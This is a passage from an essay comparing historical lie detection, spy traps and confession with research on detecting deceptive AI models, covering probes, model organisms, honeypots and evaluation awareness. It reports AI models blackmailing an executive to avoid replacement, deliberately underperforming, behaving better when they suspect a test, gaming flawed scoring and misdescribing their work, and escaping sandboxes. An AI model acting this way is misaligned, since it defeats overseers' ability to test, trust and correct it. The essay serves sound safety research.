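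Polygraphs did well above chance in these studies. Researchers score them with an accuracy index, the probability that a randomly chosen liar looks more deceptive than a randomly chosen honest person. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The National Research Council found a median of 0.86 in the laboratory studies. A 2021 meta-analysis by Charles Honts and colleagues, who are more favourable to the polygraph, put the comparison question test at 0.91. The council thought the laboratory figures were almost certainly too high for real investigations, and that accuracy in screening would be lower still. Screening questions are vague, and employees may not be sure what counts as a truthful answer to "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?"

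The council then assumed a generous accuracy index of 0.90 for the polygraph and calculated what would happen if an agency tested 10,000 employees, ten of whom were spies. The agency would have to choose how strong a reaction counts as a failure.

| | Set to catch most spies | Set to avoid false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
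| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

With the first setting, 1,606people fail and eight of them are spies, or one in 200. The likelihood ratio is 5, because 80% of the spies and 16% of the loyal employees fail. But the odds of spying start at 1 to 999, and multiplying them by 5 raises them only to about 1 to 200.

With the second setting, 41 people fail, and two of them are spies. A failure now has a likelihood ratio of about 51, but a person who fails still has a 95% chance of being loyal. The other eight spies pass, as Aldrich Ames did in 1986 and 1991. Passing is hardly any evidence of loyalty, because it lowers the chance that someone is a spy only from one in 1,000 to about one in 1,245. The test classifies more than 99.5% of the employees correctly, but an agency that declared everyone loyal without a test would classify 99.9% correctly.

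The council concluded that polygraph screening was not accurate enough for the Energy Department to rely on. It said that if agencies used the test at all, a failed result should lead to a detailed investigation and never directly to punishment. Doctors also screen with imperfect tests, but they can usually follow a positive result with a more accurate one, and no such test exists for spies. The council acknowledged that polygraph screening might deter some spies and draw admissions from others, but warned that officials who trusted it too much might relax their other precautions. The department later cut the number of employees covered from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

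### Looking inside a model

A language model handles text as long lists of numbers called activations, which it recalculates in a series of layers. Researchers who have the model's weights can record these numbers while it answers a question. To build a probe, they collect activations from answers they know to be honest and answers they know to be lies, and train a simple classifier to tell the two apart. The commonest kind multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

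score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here the h's are the activations, and training sets the w's and b so that lies tend to get high scores. The researchers then choose a threshold above which the probe raises an alarm, as a polygraph examiner decides how strong a reaction counts as a failure. Often they run the probe on ordinary, harmless conversations and set the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of them.

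In June 2026 Cooney and colleagues at AISI published a comparison of four lie detectors, two of which were probes. They first tested the detectors on models that had been told to lie. They asked each model trivia questions without special instructions and kept only those it answered correctly, which suggested that it knew the answers. Then they asked those questions again with an instruction that encouraged either honesty or lying. Some lying instructions applied pressure, some set up a role-play and some simply ordered the model to lie. Half of them also told the model to stick to the lie if challenged. The researchers used 64 instructions of each kind, about 5,000 test examples and 31 models with published weights, ranging from 2 billion to about a trillion parameters.

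For the second test they trained 13 model organisms from two versions of the Chinese model Qwen. They wrote instructions describing a hidden behaviour, collected the model's responses to them and had another model tidy up the responses. Then they trained Qwen on the tidied responses without the instructions. One organism treats every user as a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it reasons that the user is female and uses the feminine form, *allée*. When asked whether it knows the user's gender, it reasons that it does but should deny it, then replies that it has no information. Another makes deliberate mistakes in mathematics, but only when the question is in English.

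The researchers tested these models on unfamiliar tasks to see whether they held the hidden beliefs or had just memorised some denials. The gender models based on the older Qwen acted on the belief in 60% of cases, and those based on the newer Qwen did so in 78%. The mathematics models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems. These results are better evidence of belief than most earlier organisms offered, though they are not proof.

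The four detectors worked as follows:

- **The Apollo probe**, which Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research designed in 2025, learns from activations recorded while a model states facts under honest or deceptive instructions. It gives an answer the average score of all its words.
- **The Did-You-Lie probe**, which was new, asks the model afterwards whether it lied and takes the activations at the moment it says yes or no. It can therefore raise an alarm even when the model says no.
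- **The unrelated-questions classifier** is Pacchiardi's method, which here scores how strongly the model leans towards yes or no on each follow-up question.
- **The chain-of-thought judge** is another model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the conversation together with the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. It rates its confidence that the model lied from 0 to 10, and a rating of 8 or more counts as a lie.

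Cooney and colleagues scored the detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing gives 0.50. The table shows median scores for the three detectors that do not read the reasoning, along with the same accuracy index researchers use for polygraphs.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | Accuracy index, prompted lies | Accuracy index, trained lies |
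|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

All four detectors did well on prompted lies and tended to do better on more capable models. On trained lies, two of the three detectors in the table performed at about chance.

To find out why, the researchers told an ordinary Qwen model to behave like the gender models, without training it to do so. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still scored about 0.50, so they could not detect this kind of lie whether it was trained or instructed. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that training had weakened the sign it relied on. Perhaps a denial becomes routine with enough training, and the model no longer does whatever extra work goes with lying on instruction. The National Research Council similarly asked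 whether a rehearsed lie affects the body in the same way as a spontaneous one.

### The judge's 0.82

The chain-of-thought judge scored 0.82 on the trained lies, far ahead of the other detectors. Part of this lead comes from how the researchers built the test. To confirm that a model believed the opposite of what it said, they looked for the belief in its reasoning and discarded any example where it did not clearly appear. The judge then read the same reasoning, so the researchers had already removed the lies that would have been hardest for it to catch, those that left no trace in the reasoning.

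The score therefore measures how well a judge detects lies when models reason openly about them, and the judge missed some even then. When models do not write out their reasoning, the judge has little evidence to use. On prompted lies, it scored 0.95 and 0.97 for the two Qwen models used to build the organisms, but 0.53 for Llama 3.3 70B, an older model that answers directly. The researchers also never told the models to keep the lie out of their reasoning.

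A chain of thought is also something the model writes, so in Jervis's terms it may be closer to a signal than an index. It is currently valuable because many models do much of their reasoning in it. But a judge looking for conscious lies could easily miss motivated reasoning like Mythos 5's.

### Rift's perfect scores

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026), another paper from June 2026, reports a much more hopeful result: a measurement that perfectly separated lies from honest answers in several small models. The idea is that a model lying about something it knows has to handle both the truth and the falsehood, which makes its activations more complicated than usual.

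Polygraph researchers proposed a similar idea, conflict theory, in 1961. They thought a liar's habit of answering truthfully clashes with his reason to deny the truth, producing a stronger bodily reaction than either would alone. But the National Research Council noted that people react to relevant questions even when they do not have to answer aloud, and that an innocent person who expects a false accusation is also in conflict.

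Nyoma's measure is called residual rank. The activations for a passage of text form a large table of numbers, which a standard technique (singular value decomposition) breaks down into separate patterns and ranks by strength. If σ₁ is the strength of the strongest pattern, σ₂ of the next and so on, then

residual rank = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + …)

If the eight strongest patterns make up 80% of the total, the residual rank is 0.20. A higher figure means more of the activity lies outside those eight.

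Nyoma first checked that the measure was not just detecting wrong answers. He trained one copy of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to answer correctly unless the question contained a trigger word, and then to answer wrongly. He trained another copy to give the same wrong answers all the time, so it never learned the right ones. The first copy's residual rank averaged 0.165 when it answered wrongly, and the second's averaged 0.077. This is a clever control, but only the first copy's questions contained the trigger word, which may account for some of the difference.

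He then told three more recent models to lie as part of a role-play. The lie had a higher residual rank than the honest answer to the same question in 18 of 18 cases, 40 of 40 and 34 of 34. The measure worked equally well when two of the models made up their own lies in a bluffing game. Telling them to sound natural and avoid suspicion did not help them escape detection. Instructions to lie are usually longer than honest ones, and length alone raises residual rank, so Nyoma padded the honest questions with filler for one model. The lie still had a higher rank in all 20 cases.

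Most of these comparisons begin with two answers to the same question, one known to be a lie, but an examiner normally has only one answer and does not know whether it is a lie. Nyoma did not need the pairs for one model, Phi-3-mini, because every lie scored higher than every honest answer and every honest mistake. On the smallest of the three models, honest mistakes also had raised scores, so a high score from that model might mean only that it was unsure.

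Nyoma also trained probes on one family of models and tested them on another, where they did well, with an average accuracy index of 0.93. But when he padded the questions to equal length, some of the results involving Phi-3 fell sharply. For one pairing the index dropped from 0.96 to nearly zero, meaning the probe now ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. He reports this reversal but leaves it unresolved.

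The two papers' results conflict less than they appear to from the headline numbers. AISI's probes also worked on lies that models told under instruction, but failed on models trained to hide a behaviour and deny it. Nyoma did not test that kind of model. His largest model had 7 billion parameters, and he says the important case still to test is a model trained to lower its own residual rank.

### One lie in a thousand

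Even a good probe has the polygraph's problem with base rates. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest answers. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found that the published code set the threshold using the scores of individual words, instead of the average score of each answer as the paper described. With the threshold corrected, detection on a set of role-played lies fell from 96% to 73.2%.

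Suppose a company runs this corrected probe on a million answers, and one in 1,000 is deceptive:

- Of the 1,000 deceptive answers, the probe flags 732.
- Of the 999,000 honest answers, it flags 1%, or 9,990.
- Of the 10,722 alarms, 732 are correct, which is about 7%.

The likelihood ratio of an alarm is 73, better than either polygraph setting, but 93% of the alarms are still false. To make half of the alarms correct without catching fewer lies, the company would have to cut the false positive rate from 1% to about 0.07%.

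For some purposes, it is good enough if 7% of flagged answers are lies. A reviewer would read about 15 flagged answers for every real lie. Rereading the honest answers does no harm, whereas the Energy Department, at the sensitive setting, would have had to investigate 199 loyal employees for every spy. But a company that shut down a model or reported it as deceptive after one alarm would usually be wrong. Several alarms from the same model do not necessarily make the case much stronger, because whatever made the probe misjudge one honest answer may make it misjudge similar ones.

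*Rift*'s perfect scores cannot show that its false positive rate is low enough. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of honest answers would still have about a 17% chance of flagging none in a sample of 34. If one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, about 98% of that detector's alarms would be false even if it caught every lie. About 100 honest answers without a false alarm would be enough to rule out a 5% rate, but it would take about 4,300 to be 95% confident that the rate was no higher than 0.07%.

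### Finding known liars to test on

An examiner can set a sensible threshold only after trying the method on people or models whose honesty he already knows. Witch-hunters had no known witches to try a method on, but they could at least have checked whether it gave the same answer twice. In 1597 Margaret Aitken, a Scottish woman accused of witchcraft, claimed that she could recognise other witches by a mark in their eyes. Many people died on her word alone, according to National Geographic (2019), until officials brought back people she had condemned the day before, in different clothes, and she declared them innocent. This exposed her as a fraud, and the panic abruptly stopped. Officials could have used the same test at the start to find out that she could not recognise witches, although it would not have shown them who was one.

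Polygraph researchers can create known liars by having volunteers commit mock crimes, but they cannot assemble a group of real spies. Studies of real criminal cases have a different weakness, because researchers often rely on confessions to establish who was guilty. If a guilty man fails the test and confesses when the examiner presses him, the researchers count a success. If another guilty man passes, nobody presses him, and he may never appear in the data as an error. A polygraph could therefore miss many guilty people and still appear highly accurate in these studies.

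AI researchers can produce known liars much more easily, but their labels for lies and honest answers are often wrong too. Cooney and colleagues used a model to check an existing collection of supposed lies, in which Llama 3.3 70B had given wrong answers to dangerous technical questions. The checker disagreed with 34% of the labels on the lies and 13% of those on the honest answers. Many of the questions apparently had the wrong answer marked as correct, so a "lie" might be a true statement. Asking the model does not settle whether it lied, because models can confess falsely. When asked about four hidden behaviours it had never been trained to have, Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, while the two ordinary Qwen models did so in 2.5% or fewer.

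Testing a lie detector is also circular, and better labelling will not fix this. To show that a model is lying, researchers must show that it believes something other than what it says, which requires a way to detect its beliefs. They can therefore test a detector only on lies that another method has already exposed, as AISI did with the chain of thought.

The type of lie also has to match. The Apollo probe's accuracy index on the trained models was 0.75, so it still tended to score lies above honest answers. Its balanced accuracy was only 0.52 because the threshold, set on harmless conversations, was wrong for these models. Someone with a set of known lies from the same models could have moved the threshold and done better. No one has such a set for a model that might have picked up a hidden aim during ordinary training. Cooney and colleagues therefore think lie detectors may be useful as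 one of several tools in an audit, but that current ones cannot support a claim such as "there is at least a 95% chance that this model does not believe it has a hidden goal".

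## Setting tests the subject does not recognise

A careful deceiver may not lie while the examiner is watching, which leaves a lie detector with nothing to detect. The examiner can instead set up a situation in which an honest subject and a deceiver would probably act differently, and watch what the subject does. Intelligence services often do this. Churchmen did something similar with visionaries, although the visionaries usually knew what the churchmen were looking for.

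### An insulting gesture

In *Life of St. Teresa of Jesus*, the Spanish nun Teresa of Avila describes how her advisers dealt with the visions of Christ she had around 1560. Some of them were so sure she had an evil spirit that they wanted an exorcism. A priest who sometimes heard her confession told her to cross herself whenever a vision came and to make a rude gesture at it, a fist with the thumb between the first two fingers. He said the vision would stop if she did this and firmly believed it was the devil's work.

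The order tested both the vision and Teresa. The priest predicted that the gesture would drive the vision away, but her experiences became more frequent. The order was also an obedience test, which directors used to check a visionary's humility. Teresa knew this, and she did not dare to contradict the men examining her because they would have counted it against her.

She obeyed, but she often left out the gesture. She was convinced that she was looking at Christ, and the gesture reminded her of the people who had mocked him. She started holding a crucifix so that she would not have to keep crossing herself. By her account, Christ told her that she did well to obey.

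Teresa's obedience was weak evidence that her visions were genuine. An impostor would have found the order to insult them easier to follow than Teresa did, because she would have known she had made them up. A demon that knew the rule could also have recommended obedience. The order was more likely to expose someone who valued her visions above her superiors' judgment, which worried the Church but is not fraud. A later confessor, Domingo Báñez, thought the advice was bad because a picture of Christ deserved respect even if the devil had painted it.

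In his *Italian Journey*, Goethe retells a story about a better-hidden test. The pope sends Philip Neri, a Roman priest, to examine a nun with a reputation for miracles. Neri arrives soaked from the road and holds out a muddy boot for her to pull off. She refuses indignantly, and he reports that she has no humility and is therefore no saint. The nun could not fake humility because she did not know the test had begun. But plenty of humble people would also refuse a rude stranger.

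### Traps for spies

An intelligence service that suspects a leak can give each suspect a slightly different version of the same document. If the enemy acts on a false detail that appeared in only one version, the service knows which copy leaked. British officers call this a barium meal, after the liquid that patients swallow to make their insides show up on an X-ray. In 2022 Elon Musk said that Tesla had once found a leaker by sending staff emails that looked identical but had different patterns of one or two spaces between sentences. Ten such gaps allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions.

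An innocent person will rarely fail this test, though he may if someone else reads or steals his copy and leaks it. A leaker can avoid detection by comparing copies with a colleague, or by passing on a summary in his own words.

The CIA planted false information in 1986, when it did not yet know why it was losing its Soviet sources. According to officers who worked on the problem, it sent coded cables saying that particular KGB officers had agreed to spy for the United States, to see whether Moscow would recall them. Moscow did not. This was some evidence that the Soviets were not reading those cables, but the test could not expose a traitor, such as Aldrich Ames, who had not seen them. It could also have led to the death of an innocent KGB officer.

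Intelligence services also use loyal soldiers or officials as bait. The bait lets a hostile service think that he is willing to spy for it, and the service's response shows who its officers are and what they want to know. Investigators can also pose as a hostile service and approach a suspect. Earl Pitts, an FBI agent, sold secrets to Moscow from 1987 to 1992 and then stopped. After his former Soviet contact identified him, the FBI sent people to Pitts who posed as Russian intelligence officers. An honest agent would have reported the approach. Pitts took $65,000 from them over 16 months and handed over more secrets, and he later went to prison.

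### The Double-Cross System

During the Second World War, MI5 turned German spies in Britain into double agents, who sent Germany true and false information chosen by the British. The first, a Welsh electrical engineer named Arthur Owens, began transmitting to Germany from a cell in Wandsworth prison in September 1939. From January 1941, a committee under the Oxford historian John Masterman decided how much true information the agents could give away. Its members called it the Twenty Committee because XX, the Roman numeral for twenty, is also a double cross.

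MI5 needed to know whether each agent was really working for Britain and whether the Germans believed him. The agent's own word was poor evidence of his loyalty, and friendly German replies did little to show that the Germans believed him, because a service that has discovered a double agent may keep writing to him as before.

MI5 could check both from the same intercepted radio traffic that had exposed agents at the London Reception Centre. The traffic came from the Abwehr, Germany's military intelligence service. British codebreakers began reading the Abwehr's hand ciphers in 1940 and its Enigma machine ciphers in December 1941. When an agent in Britain sent a report to the Abwehr's station in Madrid, the station put it into a new code and radioed it to Berlin. The British could then read what the station had passed on, what its officers thought of the report and what Berlin wanted to know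 next.

These messages helped MI5 judge Eddie Chapman, an English safe-breaker whom the Germans dropped by parachute in December 1942 with orders to sabotage an aircraft factory. Chapman gave himself up and offered to work for Britain. For months, MI5 had been reading messages about his training in France that referred to him by his German code name. His interrogators could therefore compare his story with details he did not know they had, and it matched. MI5 faked an explosion at the factory, and the Germans later gave Chapman an Iron Cross.

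Juan Pujol, the Spaniard MI5 called Garbo, started deceiving the Germans before MI5 knew he existed. He wrote to them from Lisbon, pretending to be in Britain and taking his details from guidebooks and newspapers. In early 1942 British officers learned from the intercepts that the Germans were preparing to attack a convoy he had invented. They tracked him down and brought him to London, where he and his case officer eventually invented a network of 27 sub-agents.

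On 9 June 1944, three days after the Allied landings in Normandy, Garbo reported that they were a diversion and that the main attack would come near Calais. Within days the codebreakers read a message in which Berlin praised his recent reports as almost entirely accurate. Berlin wanted him to concentrate on the troops in south-east England, which included an army group that existed mainly on paper. German commanders kept strong forces near Calais for weeks, though historians disagree about how much of this was Garbo's doing.

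Each false report was therefore a hidden test of the Germans' trust, and the British could read the result in the intercepts. However, an Abwehr officer who praised an agent might know that the agent was false, or might want to protect his own career. Johnny Jebsen, the Abwehr officer who had recruited the double agent Dusko Popov, realised that Popov was working for the British and did not tell Berlin. This limitation mattered less for military deception, which depended on whether Berlin believed the report.

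### What a hidden test requires

A test like this works only if the subject does not know about it, because a deceiver who knew would behave well. An honest subject must also be likely to pass, or the examiner will condemn innocent people. The Double-Cross System met the first condition because the Abwehr never discovered that the British were reading its messages, and the second because officers who believed in an agent had good reason to pass his reports on.

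Examiners can dismiss a real warning when they expect honest subjects to fail the test, as the British did in the Netherlands. The Special Operations Executive (SOE), which sent agents into occupied Europe, gave each radio operator a security check, usually a deliberate mistake to make in every message. A captured operator could leave it out as a warning. Huub Lauwers did this after the Germans caught him in March 1942 and made him transmit for them. But free operators also forgot their checks, so SOE put the omission down to carelessness and kept sending agents. The Germans captured more than fifty agents, most of whom died.

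Leo Marks, SOE's head of codes, described a better test. German operators often signed off with HH, for "Heil Hitler". A British signaller ended a message to one of the Dutch radios with HH, and the operator at the other end automatically answered HH. The test worked because a Dutch agent had no reason to send that reply and a German operator had no time to think before sending it. Marks told the story in a memoir more than fifty years later, so he may have embellished the details.

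Suppose an unsuspecting deceiver fails a test half the time and an honest subject fails it 2% of the time, so that a failure has a likelihood ratio of 25. If the examiner began with a 10% suspicion, a failure raises it to about 74% and a pass lowers it to about 5%. Even a good test of this kind is therefore much better at exposing a deceiver than at clearing an honest subject, because half of the deceivers pass.

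### Tempting a model

Evaluators build similar tests, called honeypots, for AI models. They put a model in an artificial environment where it could apparently gain something by misbehaving, for example by cheating on a hard task or reading a file it has no permission to open, and record what it does. Developers use many honeypots in alignment audits.

A well-known example is *Agentic Misalignment*, which Aengus Lynch and colleagues published with Anthropic in 2025. They gave models control of an email account at a fictional company. In one version, the model could read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. In another version, the researchers first asked the model to decide whether the situation was real or a test. It blackmailed him in 55.1% of runs where it said the situation was real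 and 6.5% of runs where it said it was a test.

The second result suggests, but does not prove, that a model's behaviour can depend heavily on whether it recognises a test. The model may have been more likely to call the situation real in runs where it was already inclined towards blackmail, just as Mythos 5 was more likely to call a person simulated the further it got in attacking him. To separate cause from effect, an experimenter has to change what the model believes and keep everything else the same.

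### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested, and recent models show a lot of it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties people rely on to oversee models are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these findings, says that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs in one test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. AISI also found that recent models avoid detection by monitors more often than earlier ones.

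This could make a honeypot uninformative. Suppose that, in the test with the likelihood ratio of 25, a deceptive model considers in 96% of runs that it may be in a test, and behaves well in all of them. It takes the bait in half of the remaining 4%, which is 2% of all runs. An honest model fails just as often, so the ratio falls to 1, and neither a pass nor a failure changes the examiner's 10% suspicion. This is the worst case, since a model can consider that it may be in a test without believing it or acting on it. An honest model could also raise the question just as often.

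*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to limit what it can reach. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). But the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

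Models do not always write down such suspicions, so Anthropic also has an AI investigator examine the model's internal activity in each audit conversation. A second model scores the findings from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means the target treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), 43% of Mythos 5.2's conversations reached that level, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Examining internal activity is a little like reading the Abwehr's traffic, since the examiner has evidence other than what the subject chooses to say. However, the score depends on two other models interpreting the activity correctly.

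cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction. The objection is a good one. A model might become more careful when it suspects a test, or it might decide that nothing is real and become less careful. Anthropic asks its models to behave consistently whether or not they think someone is observing them. If Mythos 5.2 did that perfectly, even a 96% rate of suspicion would not spoil the results.

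One small experiment did measure the effect. The forum writer peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Fable 5.2 a honeypot that offered a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stricter safeguards. In some runs, peralice added an opening sentence telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave.

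| Model | Cheated without the sentence | Cheated with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The older model cheated almost as often as before, while the newer one cheated about four fifths less. Across a wider set of honeypots, the newer model cheated in only about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But when peralice gave it an ordinary programming task with flawed scoring, it exploited the flaws. It also misdescribed some of its solutions so convincingly that peralice at first thought the grader had accused it wrongly. peralice calls the work very tentative, because it took only a couple of days and the table covers a single honeypot. The added sentence may also work partly as a hint to behave. Even so, the results are consistent with a model having learned to avoid obvious traps without becoming equally honest elsewhere.

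Other developers have the same problem. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) describes research that found Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for instance, noted while reasoning that its scenario was probably fictional. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model taking a web research test worked out which test it was and decrypted the answers.

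Evaluators can try to restore the first condition by making tests more realistic. Inconsistent data or a tool that responds oddly can give a test away, as a wrong detail can expose a forged letter. Evaluators can build tests from records of real work, which include the mess and dull detail of ordinary use. They can also suppress the model's internal activity associated with suspecting a test and see whether it behaves worse. When Anthropic did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, misbehaviour rose somewhat. But interfering with a model's internals can change its behaviour for other reasons, so researchers need to compare the result with the effect of equally strong but unrelated interference.

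Making tests more realistic may help only for a while, because developers and researchers publish their tests and later models may learn about them in training. By contrast, the Twenty Committee's work stayed secret until the 1970s, when it was far too late for the Germans to use the information.

### Whether the test creates the offence

A person who would never have sought out a bribe may take one when an undercover officer keeps offering it. American courts deal with this through the defence of entrapment. In 1992 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Keith Jacobson, a Nebraska farmer who had ordered illegal material by post after government agents spent 26 months writing to him under false names. The government had not shown that he was inclined to break the law before its agents approached him. Earl Pitts would have had a much weaker case, since he had already sold secrets to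 Moscow.

Evaluators who offer a model a temptation can create misconduct in the same way. AISI once misconfigured a hacking exercise, which made it impossible to solve. The model tried persistently to cheat. It ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own test systems, which set off a security alert. It might have done nothing wrong if the task had been solvable.

But a court must decide whether a person deserves punishment, while an evaluator usually wants to know what a model will do under pressure. Real users also give models impossible tasks, often by accident, so the behaviour matters even if the test provoked it. The evaluator cannot treat the result as a rate for ordinary use, though. A model that blackmails an executive in 96% of runs of one carefully built scenario may meet nothing like it in millions of conversations. To find out how much pressure the behaviour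 takes, the evaluator can run the scenario without the threat of replacement, or with an easy honest way out, and compare the results. Investigators could not make this comparison with Jacobson, because they could not repeat the same two years with fewer letters.

### Whether fiction exaggerates misconduct

Critics of *Agentic Misalignment* pointed out that its story was implausibly neat. A model trained on thousands of thrillers may treat an affair in the emails as a cue for blackmail and continue the story that way. Its choice would then reflect what it learned from its training about how such stories usually go, and might be a poor guide to how it would treat a real executive.

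The evidence is mixed on whether models behave better when they think a scenario is not real. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed less often when it called the scenario a test, so disbelief seems to have accompanied better behaviour in that experiment. Mythos 5, however, attacked real people while reasoning that they were simulated. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that a fictional setting makes a model look worse than it is, or correct every result by the same amount.

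A model may also believe a fiction because the examiner has presented it as fact. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four security exercises in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. These models had a far better excuse than one that invents reasons to think people are simulated, so the break-ins are weaker evidence of bad intentions, though the harm to the organisations would have been much the same in either case.

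Anthropic then searched about 481 million stored transcripts for signs that a model had reached the internet. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Searching stored records avoids the problem of bait, because nobody stages anything for the model to recognise. But many of these records came from training and testing, so the search cannot show how often Claude would misbehave towards everyday users.

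## Inviting confession by removing the penalty

Besides looking for misconduct with traps or in old records, an examiner can try to make the subject better off reporting it. The Catholic Church has tried this for longer, and with more people, than anyone else. In December 2025 OpenAI published a training method that borrows from the Church's approach.

### The yearly duty and the seal

The Fourth Lateran Council of 1215 required people to confess all their sins every year, normally to their own parish priest. According to the translation in Medieval Sourcebook's *Lateran IV*, those who stayed away were to be excluded from the Church and, at death, denied Christian burial. The same decree required the priest to inquire into the circumstances of each sin, as a doctor does before choosing a remedy, and never to give the sinner away "by word, sign, or any other manner". If he needed advice, he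 had to ask for it without naming the sinner. A priest who revealed a confession would lose his office and spend the rest of his life doing penance in a strict monastery.

The seal of confession now forbids a priest to make any use of what he learns about people's lives in confession, as well as to disclose it (USCCB, *Catechism of the Catholic Church*). The law code of the Eastern Catholic churches also forbids anyone in authority to use such knowledge in governing (IntraText, *CCEO*). For example, an abbot who hears a monk confess to stealing food cannot take away the monk's key to the storeroom. The Apostolic Penitentiary (2019), a Vatican tribunal, wrote that priests must defend the seal with their lives if necessary.

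The seal of confession removed most of the worldly reasons for hiding a sin, and the promise of forgiveness gave the penitent a reason to admit it. A penitent who lied gained nothing, at least by his own beliefs, because God knew what he had left out even if the priest absolved him. In a 1551 decree (translated in *Denzinger EN 1673*), the Council of Trent taught that people who knowingly conceal some of their sins offer God nothing to forgive.

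This worked only on believers. The Waldensians whom the churchman of Passau accused of confessing for show expected nothing from a Catholic priest's absolution, so they had nothing to lose by leaving out their heresy.

### Asking without suggesting

Manuals for confessors taught priests a Latin verse for asking about the circumstances of a sin: who, what, where, with whose help, why, how and when. Some circumstances changed the kind of sin, and the Council of Trent required penitents to confess those. Stealing a cup from a church, for example, was sacrilege as well as theft.

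A priest who asked too precisely might teach the penitent a new sin. Robert of Flamborough, a confessor in Paris, wrote a manual in about 1210 with a model conversation in which the priest asks about sexual sins only in general terms. If the penitent does not understand, the priest does not explain. Robert's concern was moral, but the rule also makes the confession better evidence, because a penitent who describes something the priest has not mentioned cannot have got it from the question. Inquisitors gave up this advantage when they told a suspect that a wicked teacher must have misled him.

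General questions also make it easy to say nothing. A treatise attributed to Gerson deals with a sexual sin that he thought very common and seldom admitted. It advises the confessor to begin with a friendly question about something that happens to everyone, so that a denial shows the penitent is not being truthful, and then proceed by small steps. This is reasonable if nearly everyone is guilty, but with a rare sin it would draw false confessions from some of the many innocent people.

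### What penitents held back

Shame discouraged people from confessing. The Council of Trent compared a penitent who stayed silent to a sick man too embarrassed to show the doctor his wound. Many people preferred to confess to a travelling friar because they would meet their parish priest again in the street. Penitents also risked a penalty, since the priest could impose fasting or prayers and tell a thief to give back what he had taken.

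Penitents had to confess only the sins they could remember after examining their consciences, so a moneylender who had persuaded himself that he was doing his neighbours a favour had nothing to confess. Gerson and other writers worried about the opposite problem in scrupulous penitents, who accused themselves of sins they had not committed or kept confessing ones that a priest had already absolved.

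The priest could do little to correct either error. The usual maxim was to believe penitents, whether they spoke for or against themselves. He could not ask the neighbours without endangering the seal of confession. Because of the seal, priests also could not keep records that anyone might compare with the facts, so nobody knows how honest medieval confessions were.

### When confessors helped inquisitors

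Church authorities sometimes used confession to gather information. In 1229 a council at Toulouse, in Cathar country, required confession three times a year and treated anyone who stayed away as a suspected heretic. The historian Adriano Prosperi has shown that from 1559 confessors in Italy had orders to ask penitents whether they knew of heretics or forbidden books. Confessors had to refuse absolution to anyone who did until that person reported it to the Inquisition. Inquisitors used the same method to catch priests who made sexual advances to women in confession, so it could also protect penitents.

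Because the penitent did the reporting, the confessor kept the seal of confession. But a woman whose brother owned a Lutheran book now had to denounce him, lie to the priest or go without absolution. The historian Jessica Dalton has studied the opposite arrangement. In 1551 Pope Julius III allowed Jesuits to absolve heretics privately, without sending them to a tribunal, because some would return to the Church only in secret. Pope Sixtus V ended the privilege in 1587. Nobody can count how many people kept quiet under the first system or came forward under the second, but the Jesuits clearly thought that fear of the Inquisition kept people away.

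### OpenAI's method

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) deals with a common problem in training. A grader scores a model's answers, and the model may learn to win high scores by tricking the grader, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI's remedy is to have the model write a second report, on the principle of the confessional that nothing it admits there will count against it in training. The method has three steps:

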